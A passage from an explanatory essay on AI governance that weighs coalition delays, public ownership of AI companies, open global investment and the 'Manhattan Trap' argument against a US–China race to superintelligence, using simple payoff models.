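Members might also disagree about a delay that would benefit the coalition as a whole. Suppose the coalition's 60 percent share of the loss consists of 25 percent for the United States and 35 percent for its allies. A delay is worth $250 billion to the United States and $350 billion to the allies. If the United States bears $300 billion of the $450 billion cost, it loses $50 billion by waiting, and with a majority of the votes it could refuse to wait. The allies would gain $200 billion, so they could pay the United States to wait, but the members would need to agree on the payment before the danger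 arrived.

A coalition's membership may matter more than its size. Including China would remove much of the fear of a rival, while a coalition without China might rush almost as much as a single state. Amodei's September plan starts with safeguards at each company, then coordinates companies in democracies, and only then seeks agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so domestic measures alone would probably not be enough. A coalition that included China would have more time, but its members would need a way to catch each other cheating.

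### Public ownership

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public institutions if they fail financially. National laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities would run the computers. The laboratories would try to make AI useful rather than replace people. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, opposes public ownership in any form, including government equity stakes.

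Schneier and Sanders expect congressional oversight to make AI accountable to the public instead of investors. Thierer replies that government ownership invites political interference. His best example is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its golden share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Illinois voters may have welcomed that, but a president could use the same kind of power over an AI company to reward supporters.

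Schneier and Sanders also point out that American public laboratories have made major advances in spaceflight and nuclear power. Thierer credits the country's success in computing to competition among private firms, and warns that officials tend to protect the firms they know. The economist Alfred Kahn ran the agency that regulated airline routes and fares in the late 1970s. He thought the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that Congress should abolish it.

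Thierer's argument about competition is strong while several companies have comparable models, but much weaker once one company has a decisive lead, because there would be little competition left to protect. A decisive lead makes his warning about free speech stronger, because a government with the only leading AI could influence what people read and learn, and unlike a private monopoly it would also control the police.

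The proposal by Schneier and Sanders also fits a decisive lead badly, because a company that far ahead would be unlikely to be failing. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and at the end of November they were trading above their $83 offering price. Schneier and Sanders would also pay researchers like civil servants and let dissatisfied ones leave, which would be risky while the project still needed them.

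Public ownership might not slow development. In the delay model, public ownership raises the holder's share of the loss from 1 percent to 25 percent, but the state still keeps developing if it fears a rival enough.

### Open global investment

In Bostrom's open global investment model, people and governments around the world buy shares in private AI companies. The model could include international agreements against expropriation, but Bostrom calls it very imperfect.

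Wide ownership could reduce the fear of a rival, because a country whose citizens owned part of the leading company would gain from its success. It might also make the owners more cautious, because shareholders spread across the world would together bear much more than 1 percent of the harm from a global catastrophe. They would still have to force managers to consider losses outside the company.

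Critics have two good objections to Bostrom's model. The first is that shares go to people who already have money. The richest tenth of American households own almost nine tenths of all household-owned shares. Governments could spread the profits more widely by buying stakes for their citizens, but poor countries could afford only small ones. The second objection is that foreign shareholders could not hold a state to an agreement not to expropriate them if that state could dominate their own countries.

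Anthropic's public listing lets ordinary foreign investors buy shares in the company, but the countries that most need reassurance may be the hardest to include. The US government can block foreign stakes on security grounds, and the Chinese government has told several of its AI companies not to accept American money without clearance.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a project like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a national race to superintelligence defeats itself. They accept that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that other governments understand this, although these assumptions are usually used to support such a race.

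If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States would also have to control a system able to defeat a superpower's military, after building it with little time for safety work. If it succeeded, the few people directing the system would have enormous power at home, and American democracy might not survive. Slower progress would reduce these dangers, but Katzke and Futerman point out that it would also let rivals keep up, so the winner would not gain the advantage that motivated the race.

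There is already some evidence that China sees American AI as a threat. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and a warning about hacking is a much less serious step than a military attack.

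Supporters of racing can reply that China would build superintelligence even if the United States held back. Katzke and Futerman answer that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. For example, each government might give 4 points to both holding back, 3 to racing alone, 2 to both racing and 1 to holding back alone. If it thinks the chance that the other side holds back is *q*, holding back is worth 1 + 3*q* points on average and racing is worth 2 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one half, so inspections that made each side more confident that the other was holding back could end the race.

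But if racing alone were worth 5 points, racing would be better whatever the other side did. So the argument depends on whether a government would rather win alone than have neither side build superintelligence. A president who trusted American engineers to control the system, and American institutions to survive it, might well choose to win alone. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks an early pause would show China that the United States was serious. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

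Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could enforce an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. That was more plausible in 2024 than in late 2026, when the companies trying to automate AI research also sell AI to the public, often using the same models and data centers. So inspectors would have to look inside commercial data centers and find out what the chips were doing.
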